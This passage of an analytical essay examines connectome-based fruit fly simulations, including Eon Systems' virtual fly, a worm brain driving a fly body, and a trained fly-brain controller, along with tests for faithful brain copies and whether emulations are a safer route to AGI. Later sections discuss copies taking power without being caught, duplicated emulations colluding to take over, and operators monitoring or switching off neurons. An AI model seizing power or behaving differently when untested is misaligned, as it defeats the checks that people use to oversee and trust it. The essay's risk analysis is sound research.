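The same difference should hold in mammals, and probably matters more there. According to Mineault, function in the fly is driven by wiring that is similar from one animal to the next, while much of the function of the mammalian cortex is driven by learning. Two cortical neurons of the same type may have learned to respond to different things, so measurements from other animals would be less useful for predicting what a particular neuron does than they are in flies. Errors in synaptic strength could also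 erase what the individual had learned while leaving its reflexes intact.

Mammalian wiring follows some general rules. The Transmitter describes a map of 1,352 neurons from the mouse visual cortex in which different types of inhibitory cell tend to connect with different excitatory cells. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. Such rules could help a modeller build a plausible piece of mouse cortex, but not recover what a particular mouse remembers. Nobody has a connectome of a whole mammalian brain, so the comparison between reflexes and learning has not been tested in mammals.

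| Property | Can researchers measure it across the fly's brain now? | Evidence that it matters | Behaviour most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse sign | Mostly, by prediction from images | Strong | Feeding, telling smells apart |
| True synaptic strength | No, they use synapse counts | Strong for large errors, weak for small ones | Feeding, leg rhythms |
| Electrical synapses | No, markers are in development | Strong in two circuits | Escape, smell |
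| Excitability | No, only in selected cell types | Strong in simulations | Learning, vision, walking |
| Resting activity | Only coarsely, without separating most neurons | Strong in simulations | Steering, release from inhibition |
| Neuromodulators and internal state | No | Strong in worms and crustaceans, limited in fly models | Feeding, drinking, running or freezing |
| Plasticity | No, only at a few kinds of synapse | Strong | All learned behaviour |
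| Individual variation | Partly, from a few maps | Moderate, because reconstruction errors look similar | Compass, flight, memories of one animal |

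## Whether lifelike movement shows a faithful copy

The simulations of a fly's brain and nerve cord that Minnick's group and Muñoz Arias built in 2026 had to be repaired by hand before they could signal an escape jump. Yet in March of that year Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats. Eon had used an older wiring map that didn't include the nerve cord. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal".

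These simulations differ most in what connects the brain to the body. Minnick's had no trained controller, so mistakes in the simulated nervous system were visible in the fly's movement, as when it turned the wrong way. Eon's virtual body came with software that could already make it walk.

### Eon's virtual fly

Two days after the announcement, the company explained its method in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined three published models. The brain is Shiu's simulation, and Lappalainen's flyvis model supplies the vision. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that its developers made from an X-ray scan of a real one. A program connects them in a loop:

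1. Something happens to the virtual body, such as dust settling on it, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The program calculates how the brain model responds.
3. It reads the activity of a few chosen output neurons and converts this into simple commands, such as to walk forward or turn.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

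Eon concedes that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. Each leg of a walking fly takes 7 to 15 steps a second, so the brain model can send only about four to ten commands during each step.

The team chose the output neurons because earlier experiments had linked them to particular actions. oDN1 sets the forward speed, and DNa01 and DNa02 steer. Antennal descending neurons start grooming, and MN9, the motor neuron from Shiu's feeding tests, starts eating. Eon notes that a real fly's descending neurons work in groups rather than each controlling a single action.

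The brain model supplies only a speed and a direction, and a controller trained to imitate walking flies works out what the six legs should do. In a living fly, the nerve cord does this. According to The Transmitter, the 2026 female map suggests that local circuits are the building blocks of behaviour, and that weaker long-range connections with the brain link them. Eon therefore left out much of the nervous system that makes a fly walk.

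Eon compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to predict where a fly will go, but it means the leg movements, which make the video so lifelike, are evidence about the controller and not the connectome.

The brain activity displayed next to the fly is also less informative than it looks. Eon calls the visual model's activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

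### The claim and Eon's own caveats

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy", based only on its connections, their synapse counts and signs, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The announcement gives no method for measuring this. The figure probably comes from Shiu and colleagues, who had reported the same accuracy for their predictions, mostly about feeding. None of those predictions were about whether a virtual fly walks, steers or finds food as a real one does.

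Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross also claimed, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The technical account is much more careful. It says that the links between brain and body were somewhat arbitrary and set by hand, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. It also warns against taking the results as proof that structure alone can recover the fly's whole repertoire. Andregg's announcement acknowledged that the team couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the virtual fly can't form long-term memories.

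Kenneth Hayworth, a private adviser to Eon who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised against using the word "uploaded" without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and now works at Eon, told The Transmitter that the system was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

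Critics pointed out that a short script could have produced much the same video with about three rules: groom when dusty, eat on reaching food, and otherwise walk towards the food. The body's controllers would do the rest. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, makes a similar argument about random signals. It says that the body model can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal-looking step, and that the virtual world may be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

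The critics are right about the movements, but the brain model has some influence on which action the fly takes. A random signal would make the fly groom whether or not it was dusty. Shiu's results for feeding and grooming carry over to Eon's fly, and the feeding results depended on the real wiring. Both sets of results were already in print in 2024, so the video adds little evidence for them.

Even the eating may depend partly on the links that Eon set by hand. Food touching a leg or the proboscis activates taste neurons in the brain model. But when Minnick's group and Muñoz Arias stimulated the legs' sugar-sensing neurons in simulations with the same kind of model neuron, MN9 never responded. If Eon's fly starts to eat when only its leg touches food, the company may have bypassed a step that the connectome model can't yet perform.

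Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon could check this by replacing its brain model with a shuffled one and leaving everything else unchanged. I expect the fly would still walk smoothly whenever it was commanded to, but would lose the connection between what it senses and what it does.

The fly would still look lifelike in a short clip. Outsiders couldn't run this test when the video came out because Eon had released the code for the brain model but not the code linking it to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

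### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill, whose group found the walking circuit in the fly's nerve cord, began testing such models in December 2025. They released the results as *The digital sphinx* two weeks after Eon's announcement. Their team gave a simulated fly body the nervous system of a worm.

The worm's 302 neurons have graded activity, connection strengths based on synapse counts, and signs based on each neuron's transmitter. The fly's body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of its legs and body and how fast these are changing, and 42 actuators, which turn the leg joints. At each moment $t$, the system works roughly like this:

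$$u_t = R\,\tanh(s_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t), \qquad a_t = D(m_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the list of 148 sensor readings, adjusted to a common scale. $R$ is a table of random numbers that mixes the readings into 82 signals, one for each of the worm's sensory neurons. The mixing ignores what those neurons do in a worm, so a neuron that detects smells may receive the angle of a fly's knee. $F$ is the worm's wiring, which updates the activity $x_t$ of all the neurons. $D$, the decoder, is an artificial neural network that converts the activity $m_t$ of the worm's motor neurons into 42 turning forces, $a_t$.

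Brunton's team trained only the decoder, keeping the worm's connections and the random table fixed. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the virtual legs followed the recorded movements of real walking flies.

The result was highly realistic fly walking, with natural joint movements and well-coordinated legs. A worm has no legs, and its whole nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly has motor neurons controlling its legs. Brunton's team concluded that the model was biologically meaningless and taught them nothing about either animal.

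One explanation for the result is that the worm's neurons act like the network in reservoir computing, an engineering method in which a fixed, often random network turns its input into a rich mixture of signals and only the final readout is trained. The fly's sensors report where its legs are, and the worm's neurons pass on a scrambled version of that information. The decoder can learn to unscramble enough of it to set each leg's next movement. The regular rhythms in the simulated neurons came from the stepping legs, which sent rhythmic signals back to them.

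### The reviewers' objections

Three reviewers commented on the study for the journal *eLife*, which judged the evidence for the study's basic claim solid but asked for more analysis. The reviewers' main complaint was that Brunton's team hadn't run the obvious control, a randomly connected network, which the team asserts would have done as well as the worm's connectome. The first reviewer suggested replacing the worm's brain with a random network, a shuffled connectome, or some simpler system. The version published in August 2026 had not been revised in response.

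The missing control matters for explaining the result, because a crawling worm also makes rhythmic movements. Two reviewers suggested that the decoder might have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and adapted it to the fly's legs. If so, the worm's wiring contributed to the walking, and a random network might walk less well. Even then, lifelike walking wouldn't be evidence of a faithful copy, because a worm's rhythm circuit is the wrong circuit for a fly.

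Walking may also be too easy a test. Many different networks can produce a rhythm, and the third reviewer suspected that the worm's connectome would be harder to adapt to visual navigation, or to a circuit like the fly's compass. This seems likely, because during walking the sensors continuously measure the legs' position, so the decoder needs little information from the brain. To remember a heading in the dark, the brain has to hold information that the senses no longer supply. In Liu's untrained compass models, randomly rewired networks never held a bump of activity. A trained decoder might do better, but it couldn't recover a heading that the network had lost.

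The third reviewer also asked how Brunton's team would have known that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and connected its senses correctly. The team knew the brain was wrong only because they had chosen it. They could not have learned from the results that a model with a fly's brain was meaningless, because the video would have looked as good and the neurons would still have been active in time with the legs.

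The first reviewer thought the warning should extend to any model with many trained parameters. The reviewer also noted that some modellers defend reinforcement learning as a stand-in for the way a developing animal tunes its nervous system. That defence might apply to training the properties of real neurons, although Brunton's team say that training the connectome itself would have made their model even harder to interpret. The defence is much weaker for a decoder that corresponds to no part of the animal.

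### How much evidence a realistic gait provides

The value of a successful demonstration depends on how often an unfaithful copy would succeed too. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{lifelike movement} \mid \text{faithful copy})}{P(\text{lifelike movement} \mid \text{unfaithful copy})}$$

Suppose a new brain model has a 1% chance of being faithful. Suppose also that a faithful copy would walk realistically 95% of the time, and an unfaithful one with a trained decoder 90% of the time. Seeing the model walk realistically would then raise the chance that it is faithful to only about 1.05%. If unfaithful copies walked realistically just 1% of the time, the same observation would raise it to about 49%.

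These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the missing control matters so much. A shuffled network is only one kind of unfaithful copy. A model with the right wiring but the wrong neuron properties might also walk well, so outperforming shuffled networks doesn't justify the full rise to 49%.

### A fly connectome that learned to walk

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the 2024 map of the fly's brain as the controller for a virtual fly and compared the real wiring with altered versions. They aimed partly to find better designs for artificial controllers, and did not claim to have copied a fly.

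Each neuron in their network has a state made up of 32 numbers, where a real neuron might have a voltage. The network updates these states by

$$M_t = W H_t, \qquad h_{v,t+1} = f(M_{v,t}, \eta_v)$$

$H_t$ contains the states of all the neurons, and $W$ is the fixed table of synapse counts and signs. $M_{v,t}$ is therefore the total input to neuron $v$. The function $f$ is a small trained network that all the neurons share, and $\eta_v$ is a set of trained numbers that lets each neuron respond differently.

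The connections to the body are trained as well. An encoder compresses 1,253 measurements of the body and its surroundings into a short summary and sends it to every sensory neuron, so a taste neuron receives the same information as one from the eye. A decoder turns the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body. As in Eon's fly, there is no simulated nerve cord.

The connectome network first learned to copy an ordinary artificial network that could already control the virtual fly, using only runs in which that network had succeeded. It then improved through reinforcement learning. The finished controller could start walking from rest, walk straight and turn. A separately trained version could fly, with a built-in pattern generator supplying the basic wingbeat.

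Jin and colleagues trained several other networks in the same way and measured how many degrees each virtual fly's orientation strayed from its target.

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning at 7 radians/s while walking at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.84 | 13.55 |
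| Random, all connections equal | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The most useful control is the rewired network, which keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs but changes its partners. However, the main comparison gives the fly wiring an advantage, because only the fly wiring has synapse counts and signs. When all connections are equal, the fly wiring's lead falls from 5.3 degrees to 2.6 in the fast turn but hardly changes on the straight walk. When Jin and colleagues also removed the trained numbers for individual neurons, the fly wiring's error in the fast turn rose to 13.23 degrees, almost the same as for the rewired network, which still had its trained numbers.

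The network with the fly's wiring also learned faster. During the imitation stage, it matched the ordinary network's actions more closely than the rewired and random networks did after the same amount of training. This is good evidence that the arrangement of connections in a fly's brain helps a network learn to control a fly's body, and the result is useful to engineers.

Lifelike movement doesn't show that the simulated neurons do the same jobs as the real ones. Rewiring the network as a control destroys many features at once, including the match between the left and right sides of the brain and the grouping of neurons into regions. Any of these might help a network learn to steer a symmetrical body, whatever the individual neurons do. A more precise control would preserve those broad features and swap connections only among similar neurons.

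Another reason for doubt is that Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, the same error that made Shiu's feeding model much less accurate. Jin's network still walked well, presumably because training compensated for the error. If training can compensate for an error this large, walking well is only weak evidence that the rest of the copy is right.

Jin and colleagues also found that different classes of neuron, such as sensory and motor neurons, developed different patterns of activity, which didn't happen in the fully random network. They consider the patterns consistent with recordings from real flies. But a difference between broad classes doesn't show that individual neurons match, and they report this comparison only for the random network, not for the rewired one.

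### Connecting the muscles

At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington in November 2026, Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a model with a more realistic link between the nervous system and the body. According to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a news report by 许 (2026) for China Science Daily, the team reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and joined it to the map of the nerve cord. They linked each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry their signals.

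The team extended the approach behind the flyvis models to movement. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies making such movements. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

These results are more informative than a lifelike gait because they concern identified neurons that experimenters can also record and activate in real flies. Xu doesn't say whether the recordings were used in the training or whether a shuffled nerve cord would produce the same pattern, and both would be important to know. Helen Yang of Oregon Health & Science University, who helped build the connectome, called the approach very promising and was looking forward to trying the model once the team released it.

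| Model | Nervous system | From senses to neurons | From neurons to movement | Compared with altered wiring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eon's fly | Fly brain | Set by hand | A few chosen neurons and a trained walking controller | None reported |
| Digital sphinx | Worm | Random and fixed | Trained decoder | No |
| Jin's controller | Fly brain | Trained encoder | Trained decoder | Yes |
| Muscle-level fly | Includes the fly nerve cord | Matched to real receptors | Matched to 96 leg muscles | None reported |

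Matching the muscles to their motor neurons prevents training from compensating for a mistake by changing which muscle each neuron controls. If the wrong motor neuron fires, the wrong muscle contracts. But training can still adjust the neurons' unknown properties until the fly walks, and the work on lobsters suggests that many different sets of values might produce walking.

### Flies that play video games

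After the male fly's map came out in September 2026, programmers connected it to video games. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, Alex Wormuth fed each frame of the shooting game *Doom* into the simulated sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control the game. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons to encourage learning. Jessica Paquette used the same map to play *Super Mario 64*, and Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes Mario jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls.

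Some of the more skilful demonstrations reveal less about the connectome. Mineault found that several projects trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome itself, which makes the original wiring "beside the point". Another hobby project, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), uses the connectome to drive a small walking machine and sends the machine's movements back to the simulated fly's senses of balance and leg position. Its developer notes that the *Doom* and *Mario* systems lack this kind of feedback.

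The games are also poor tests because no real fly plays them. If the copy walks Mario into a wall, nobody can say whether a real fly's brain connected to the same controls would have done the same.

### Tests for a copied brain

Researchers have already used several better tests, each on at least one simulation. The simplest is to shuffle the wiring and see whether the behaviour survives, as Shiu's group did for feeding. If the links to the body were trained, each shuffled network needs its own links, trained for as long as the originals. Otherwise it may fail only because its links were trained for a different network. Shuffling in stages also helps, first changing all the connections, then keeping the number each neuron has, then exchanging partners only within a cell type. The mildest shuffle that spoils the behaviour shows how much detail the copy needs.

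Modellers should also set the links between the nervous system and the body from anatomy or recordings before the test, and not adjust them afterwards. The virtual animal would probably move less gracefully, but its mistakes would be informative. Minnick's group noticed the problem with steering because no trained controller corrected the turn. If a trained controller is unavoidable, modellers could train it once, then change the brain model and check whether the movement changes as it would in a living fly.

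A third test is to silence neurons in the model, predict what the animal will lose, and then silence the same neurons in living flies. The digital sphinx would fail at once, because silencing one of its worm neurons doesn't predict the effect of silencing any neuron in a fly. A model that combines a fly's connectome with a powerful decoder could fail more subtly. The decoder may draw on so many neurons that losing any one cell type has little effect in the model, whereas a real fly may depend on that cell type completely. The predictions should include neurons that the model predicts are unnecessary, as Shiu's did for the response to water, because otherwise a model that predicted damage from every lesion would look better than it is.

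The simulated neurons' activity should also match recordings not used to build the model. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that this match matters more than how well a copy performs a task, and wants to see it both when the fly is doing nothing in particular and when it is busy. The digital sphinx shows how a match can mislead. Any network that receives signals from stepping legs will become active in time with the steps, so a similar rhythm in the model and the fly is weak evidence of a faithful copy. The match has to be closer than a network with shuffled wiring would achieve with the same body.

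Finally, modellers can test the copy in a situation that wasn't used to design or train it. They could remove one of its legs, or cover Eon's virtual fly with dust just as it reaches food. A script would follow whichever rule its programmer had put first, but a brain model's response would depend partly on its wiring, and researchers could compare that response with what real flies do. Dhawan's optical illusion was a test of this kind, and the flyvis models failed it.

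## Whether a faithful copy can be trusted without being understood

Researchers can test a copied brain in only a small fraction of the situations it might face. Anyone who deployed it would have to trust it in the rest. Some supporters of brain emulation think that trust would be reasonable even if nobody understood how the brain works, because a copy with the original's inner mechanism should act as the original would.

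### The argument for trusting a copy

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How a brain responds to any situation depends on its mechanism, down to some level of detail.
2. The copy has the same mechanism as the original, down to that level.
3. The original was trustworthy.
4. So the copy will be trustworthy too, even in situations that nobody has tested.

The idea that the same mechanism gives the same behaviour comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, but they don't say that a faithful copy would be safe. The workshop behind their roadmap deliberately avoided ethics and social consequences.

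Others added the claim that emulations could be trusted. Anna Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would offer a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, she called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs", because they would have human values.

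Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford, contains the shortest version of the argument. It describes emulation as a way to make software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Some participants hoped to develop emulations early enough to reduce the danger from AI that doesn't share human values. Michael Andregg, now of Eon Systems, attended the meeting. His company says it wants emulation to help people flourish in a world with superintelligence.

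### Finding the right level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan requires the brain to have what they call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details below a certain scale. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following every atom, but they can't ignore the small swirls in a turbulent fluid, because those affect the large ones. If the brain is like the laser, modellers could, for example, replace the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale separation.

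Nobody knows the right scale. At a 2007 workshop, most experts favoured a level of detail between two kinds of model. The simpler one is a network of spiking neurons whose synapses change over time. The more detailed one also tracks ion channels and the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in each part of a cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain would take up 8,000 terabytes in the simpler version and a million in the more detailed one. Two participants thought an even simpler model might do, and two thought the first emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes. Shiu's fly model is less detailed than the simpler version because its synapses never change.

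How much detail a copy needs may also depend on how long it has to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, separates the rules for how a neuron responds from moment to moment from the rules for how it changes over hours and days. Most demonstrations include only the moment-to-moment rules. A copy of a human brain made this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

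The memo's author suspects that small errors in the slower rules, which govern how the brain changes, would change a person's character. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and sedatives called benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories. Yet patients who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. A copy with slightly wrong rules for change might therefore resemble the original person after long-term drug use, with a different personality and way of learning. The drug evidence is only suggestive, because benzodiazepines also strengthen inhibition immediately, which affects the moment-to-moment rules too. If the memo is right, a copy could seem faithful during an hour of conversation and become a different person over the following month.

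### What the scan copies and what training fills in

Ordinary tests are bad at finding faults in rarely used pathways. Suppose a copy lacks a pathway that matters in one situation in 10,000. If testers try 1,000 situations at random, the copy has about a 90% chance of passing them all, since $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{1000} \approx 0.905$. They would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. Some situations, such as an opportunity to take power without being caught, are also hard to stage convincingly.

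A microscope records a synapse that the brain uses once a year as clearly as one it uses every second. An imitation trained only on behaviour, such as a language model trained on a diary, can miss whatever rarely shows up in that behaviour. This is the best reason to trust a copy of a brain more than an imitation of its behaviour.

The advantage applies only to what the scan records, though, not to values that modellers find by training. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that a project to copy people "degrades its safety case" whenever it fills a gap by training. The resulting copy might match a person for 30 seconds, then diverge as its artificial learning rules take effect. It is also much easier to train a system to be useful than to train it to be human in the relevant ways.

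Modellers may have to work without recordings of individual cells across a whole human brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect will probably remain out of reach permanently, for physical and ethical reasons. Like the Asterisk essay, they propose inferring the missing values from structure, using a rule learned in small animals. These inferences would be better grounded than values chosen to make the copy perform well, but an error in the rule for one kind of neuron would affect every neuron of that kind.

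### Independent and systematic errors

People who expect imperfect copies to work often point out that neural networks are robust. Engineers can remove some of an artificial network's connections, or round its weights, without doing much harm, and living brains cope with constant noise. How much this robustness helps a copied brain depends on whether the copy's errors are independent of one another.

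Suppose a neuron receives $N$ equally strong inputs, and each strength in the copy is wrong by a random amount, typically a fraction $\sigma$ of the true value. The errors partly cancel, so the total is typically wrong by a fraction $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 inputs and 20% errors, that is 2%. But if every strength is 20% too high, the total is 20% too high however many inputs there are.

Inhibition makes the problem worse. Suppose a neuron has 100 excitatory and 90 inhibitory inputs, each with a strength of 1.

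| Error in the copy | Net input |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Each strength independently wrong by about 20% | 10, give or take 2.8 |
| Every strength 20% too high | 12 |
| Only inhibitory strengths 20% too high | −8 |

When excitation and inhibition nearly balance, even independent errors can matter. A systematic error in one kind of synapse can silence a neuron that should be active.

The effect of a systematic error also varies between circuits. Shiu's feeding model tolerated much larger errors than the trained compass networks did.

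Drugs show what a systematic error can do to a person. An ordinary 100-microgram dose of LSD changes perception and thought for hours. If a hundredth of that dose reaches the brain, it supplies about 11 molecules for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. So few molecules can have this effect because the drug acts on the same kinds of receptor throughout the brain. A copying method that got one kind of receptor wrong would introduce errors just as widely.

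One reply is that systematic errors should be easy to find because they show up in small samples, just as LSD's effects are visible in a small group of neurons in a dish. Researchers could copy a little tissue of each kind, compare it with the living tissue, and correct the method before copying a whole brain. This works well for errors that are always present, but less well for an error that appears only when the brain releases a certain hormone, because the testers would have to know to add that hormone.

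### Copying animals first

Researchers could also test the whole procedure on animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting complete data on worms, fish and flies to find out which biological details a faithful copy needs. The team that won second prize at the Foresight Institute workshop had a similar plan for checking memory. They wanted to find the simplest set of neurons that could hold a memory, copy those neurons, check that the memory had survived, and then move on to larger systems.

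Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who knew a particular animal should be able to recognise its copy. Experimenters could go further by training some mice and not others, copying them all, and asking testers who don't know which is which to identify the copies of trained mice. With enough mice, they could estimate how often copying fails.

The 2026 memo recommends copying at least one whole mouse, and probably many, before attempting a person. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the scan misses an important molecule, nobody can measure it later. A cautious project might also copy monkeys.

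Success in several species would be good evidence that researchers had found the right level of detail. It would be weaker evidence about whether a human copy could be trusted with responsibility, because copying a mouse can't show whether a human copy would keep promises or misuse authority. According to the memo, behaviour over long periods is also especially hard to validate, and a person's judgement may take years to go wrong.

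### When the copy no longer lives as the original did

Even a perfect copy does only what the original would have done in the same circumstances, and a copy's circumstances could be very different. Salamon pointed out that people could run an emulation faster than a living brain, duplicate it, or save it at a moment of peak productivity and restart it from there. She thought these options might help with safety. She calculated that if the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and could run its emulations 1,000 times faster than real time, the emulations would have 4,000 years to work on safety.

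The 2026 memo gives a much lower estimate of speed. It estimates that a human emulation would need around 20,000 high-end AI chips, cost $40,000 an hour, and run at most about five times as fast as a living brain. In four calendar years, the emulated person would then experience at most about 20 years, rather than 4,000. At either speed, the plan depends on that person staying sane and keeping the same values, though nobody has ever lived as an emulation.

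Duplication also changes the risk, because copies are likely to share the same weaknesses. If an organisation gives great power to 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of abusing it, about ten probably will, and the others may be able to stop them. If it instead gives that power to 1,000 copies of one such person, most likely none will abuse it, but nearly all may if the original had a weakness that the job brings out. The copies would become less alike as their lives diverged. Even so, they could find it unusually easy to cooperate, and Salamon warns that such a group might take over.

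A copy departs most clearly from the original when people edit it. Salamon says that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once people change them to improve them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also thinks modified emulations would be harder to predict. If a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, making that person much more intelligent could alter it far more.

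The person who was copied may have been less trustworthy than people thought. Bostrom questions whether human nature is a desirable template. People usually earn trust while others can watch them, refuse to help them or take them to court. Their good conduct under those conditions is weaker evidence of how they would act if they ran at five times the speed and had a thousand loyal duplicates.

One strong reply from supporters, made in Salamon's abstract, is that existing knowledge of human psychology could help people choose whom to copy and design institutions that give the copies good incentives. No comparable knowledge exists for an entirely new kind of mind. But psychology describes ordinary people, so it would be most useful for unedited copies living something like an ordinary human life.

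### Near-copies and brain-like AI

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom wrote that a cruder technology would probably arrive before faithful copies and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". The reading group's summary adds that copying a person's values might require more fidelity than making an emulation that can do useful work. If so, a company could have an emulation good enough to sell before it could make one that can be trusted.

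Bostrom also expected the research to lead to neuromorphic AI, which is based loosely on how the brain works, before it produced even a distorted copy. He considers neuromorphic AI the least safe route to AGI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares its safety with that of emulation and of AI designed from scratch. A neuromorphic system could have some of the brain's abilities without the rest of what makes a person behave decently, and the parts copied from the brain could be hard to interpret.

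*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is largely about this risk. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful, but expects most projects to stop between 5% and 95% of the way there. Anyone who can copy a whole brain could already copy a small piece of cortex, and AI developers would have a strong incentive to use whatever made that piece work. The essay says that the company Flourish has already raised $500 million, and that a neuroscientist there hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

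Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation, and Anders Sandberg answered an earlier version of this objection. According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the foundation's account of a 2019 workshop, they concluded that emulation wouldn't necessarily reveal much that AI researchers could use, because copying a brain need not involve understanding its algorithms. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser had written a report on an earlier workshop about the same problem. In an online discussion of it, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one commenter also guessed that much emulation research could avoid helping neuromorphic AI, but admitted knowing little about the field.

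This reply works only if researchers can copy without understanding. The essay's author doubts they can, because they would need working models of small parts to fill gaps and test their methods. The fly research also suggests this. As researchers learn more in order to make a copy safe, they may also learn more that is useful for building something else.

The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, mainly because neuroscience has contributed little to AI. The essay's author would answer that neuroscience hasn't yet got far enough to contribute much. Both could be right if the effect is small now and grows as emulation gets closer. But the memo also predicts that AGI will arrive well before human emulation. If so, developers will have less need to borrow from the brain, and emulation will come too late to be the safer route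 to AGI.

Even a faithful emulation of a trustworthy person would need protection from thieves, who could duplicate it, edit it, or restart it until it did what they wanted. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favoured developing emulation openly. They concluded that openness would probably make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't.

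### What understanding would add

People trust each other without knowing how brains work. Their trust draws on long experience of other people, who have similar brains and live in similar conditions. People could extend some of that trust to a copy that researchers had shown to be faithful. But if a copy might be slightly wrong, or would live in very different conditions, anyone deciding whether to deploy it needs other evidence. Understanding how the copy works could provide some of it.

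Understanding a copy helps to predict its failures. Because Shiu's group knew that their simulated brain was silent at rest, they could say which kinds of circuit it would simulate inaccurately without having to test every circuit. If the operators of a copied human brain knew that its simulated stress hormones were unreliable, they could keep it away from emergencies.

Understanding a copy can also put limits on its behaviour. If experiments confirm that a fly can't walk without E1 and E2, the neuron types from the simulated walking circuit, someone running a copy could watch those neurons, or switch them off, and be confident that the fly wouldn't walk. A long record of the fly standing still wouldn't justify the same confidence. Nobody knows of a comparable set of neurons for deceiving people or seizing power, and there may not be one.

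Repair depends on understanding too. Researchers could correct the sign of the fly's APL neurons only because physiologists already knew what those neurons do. If a copy of a trusted person began to act strangely, its operators would have to decide whether the cause was a copying error, a reaction to life inside a computer, or a change of mind that the original would also have had. Each cause calls for a different response, and the operators might not be able to identify it from the behaviour alone.

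The 2026 memo argues that AI systems may be easier to trust than emulations, because developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. The comparison is a little unfair, since an emulation's operators could record every simulated neuron. They could also repeat experiments from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a living brain. If people studied a copy before giving it responsibility, it could become the best tool for understanding the original, even if nobody understood the copy at first.

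Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to decide which data to collect and some knowledge of higher-level behaviour to test the result. They expected that knowledge to fall far short of explaining thought. It might be enough to build a copy but not to decide what the copy should be allowed to do.

### Proposed standards for validating a copy

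Zanichelli and colleagues separate two questions that public claims often combine: whether a model has enough of the right parts to count as an emulation, and how closely it matches the original. To answer the first, they rate a model on seven features, including its wiring, cell types, neuromodulation and plasticity. A copy that meets their minimum isn't necessarily accurate. It may not even be able to learn because, according to the essay on the harms of emulation research, the minimum doesn't seem to require plasticity.

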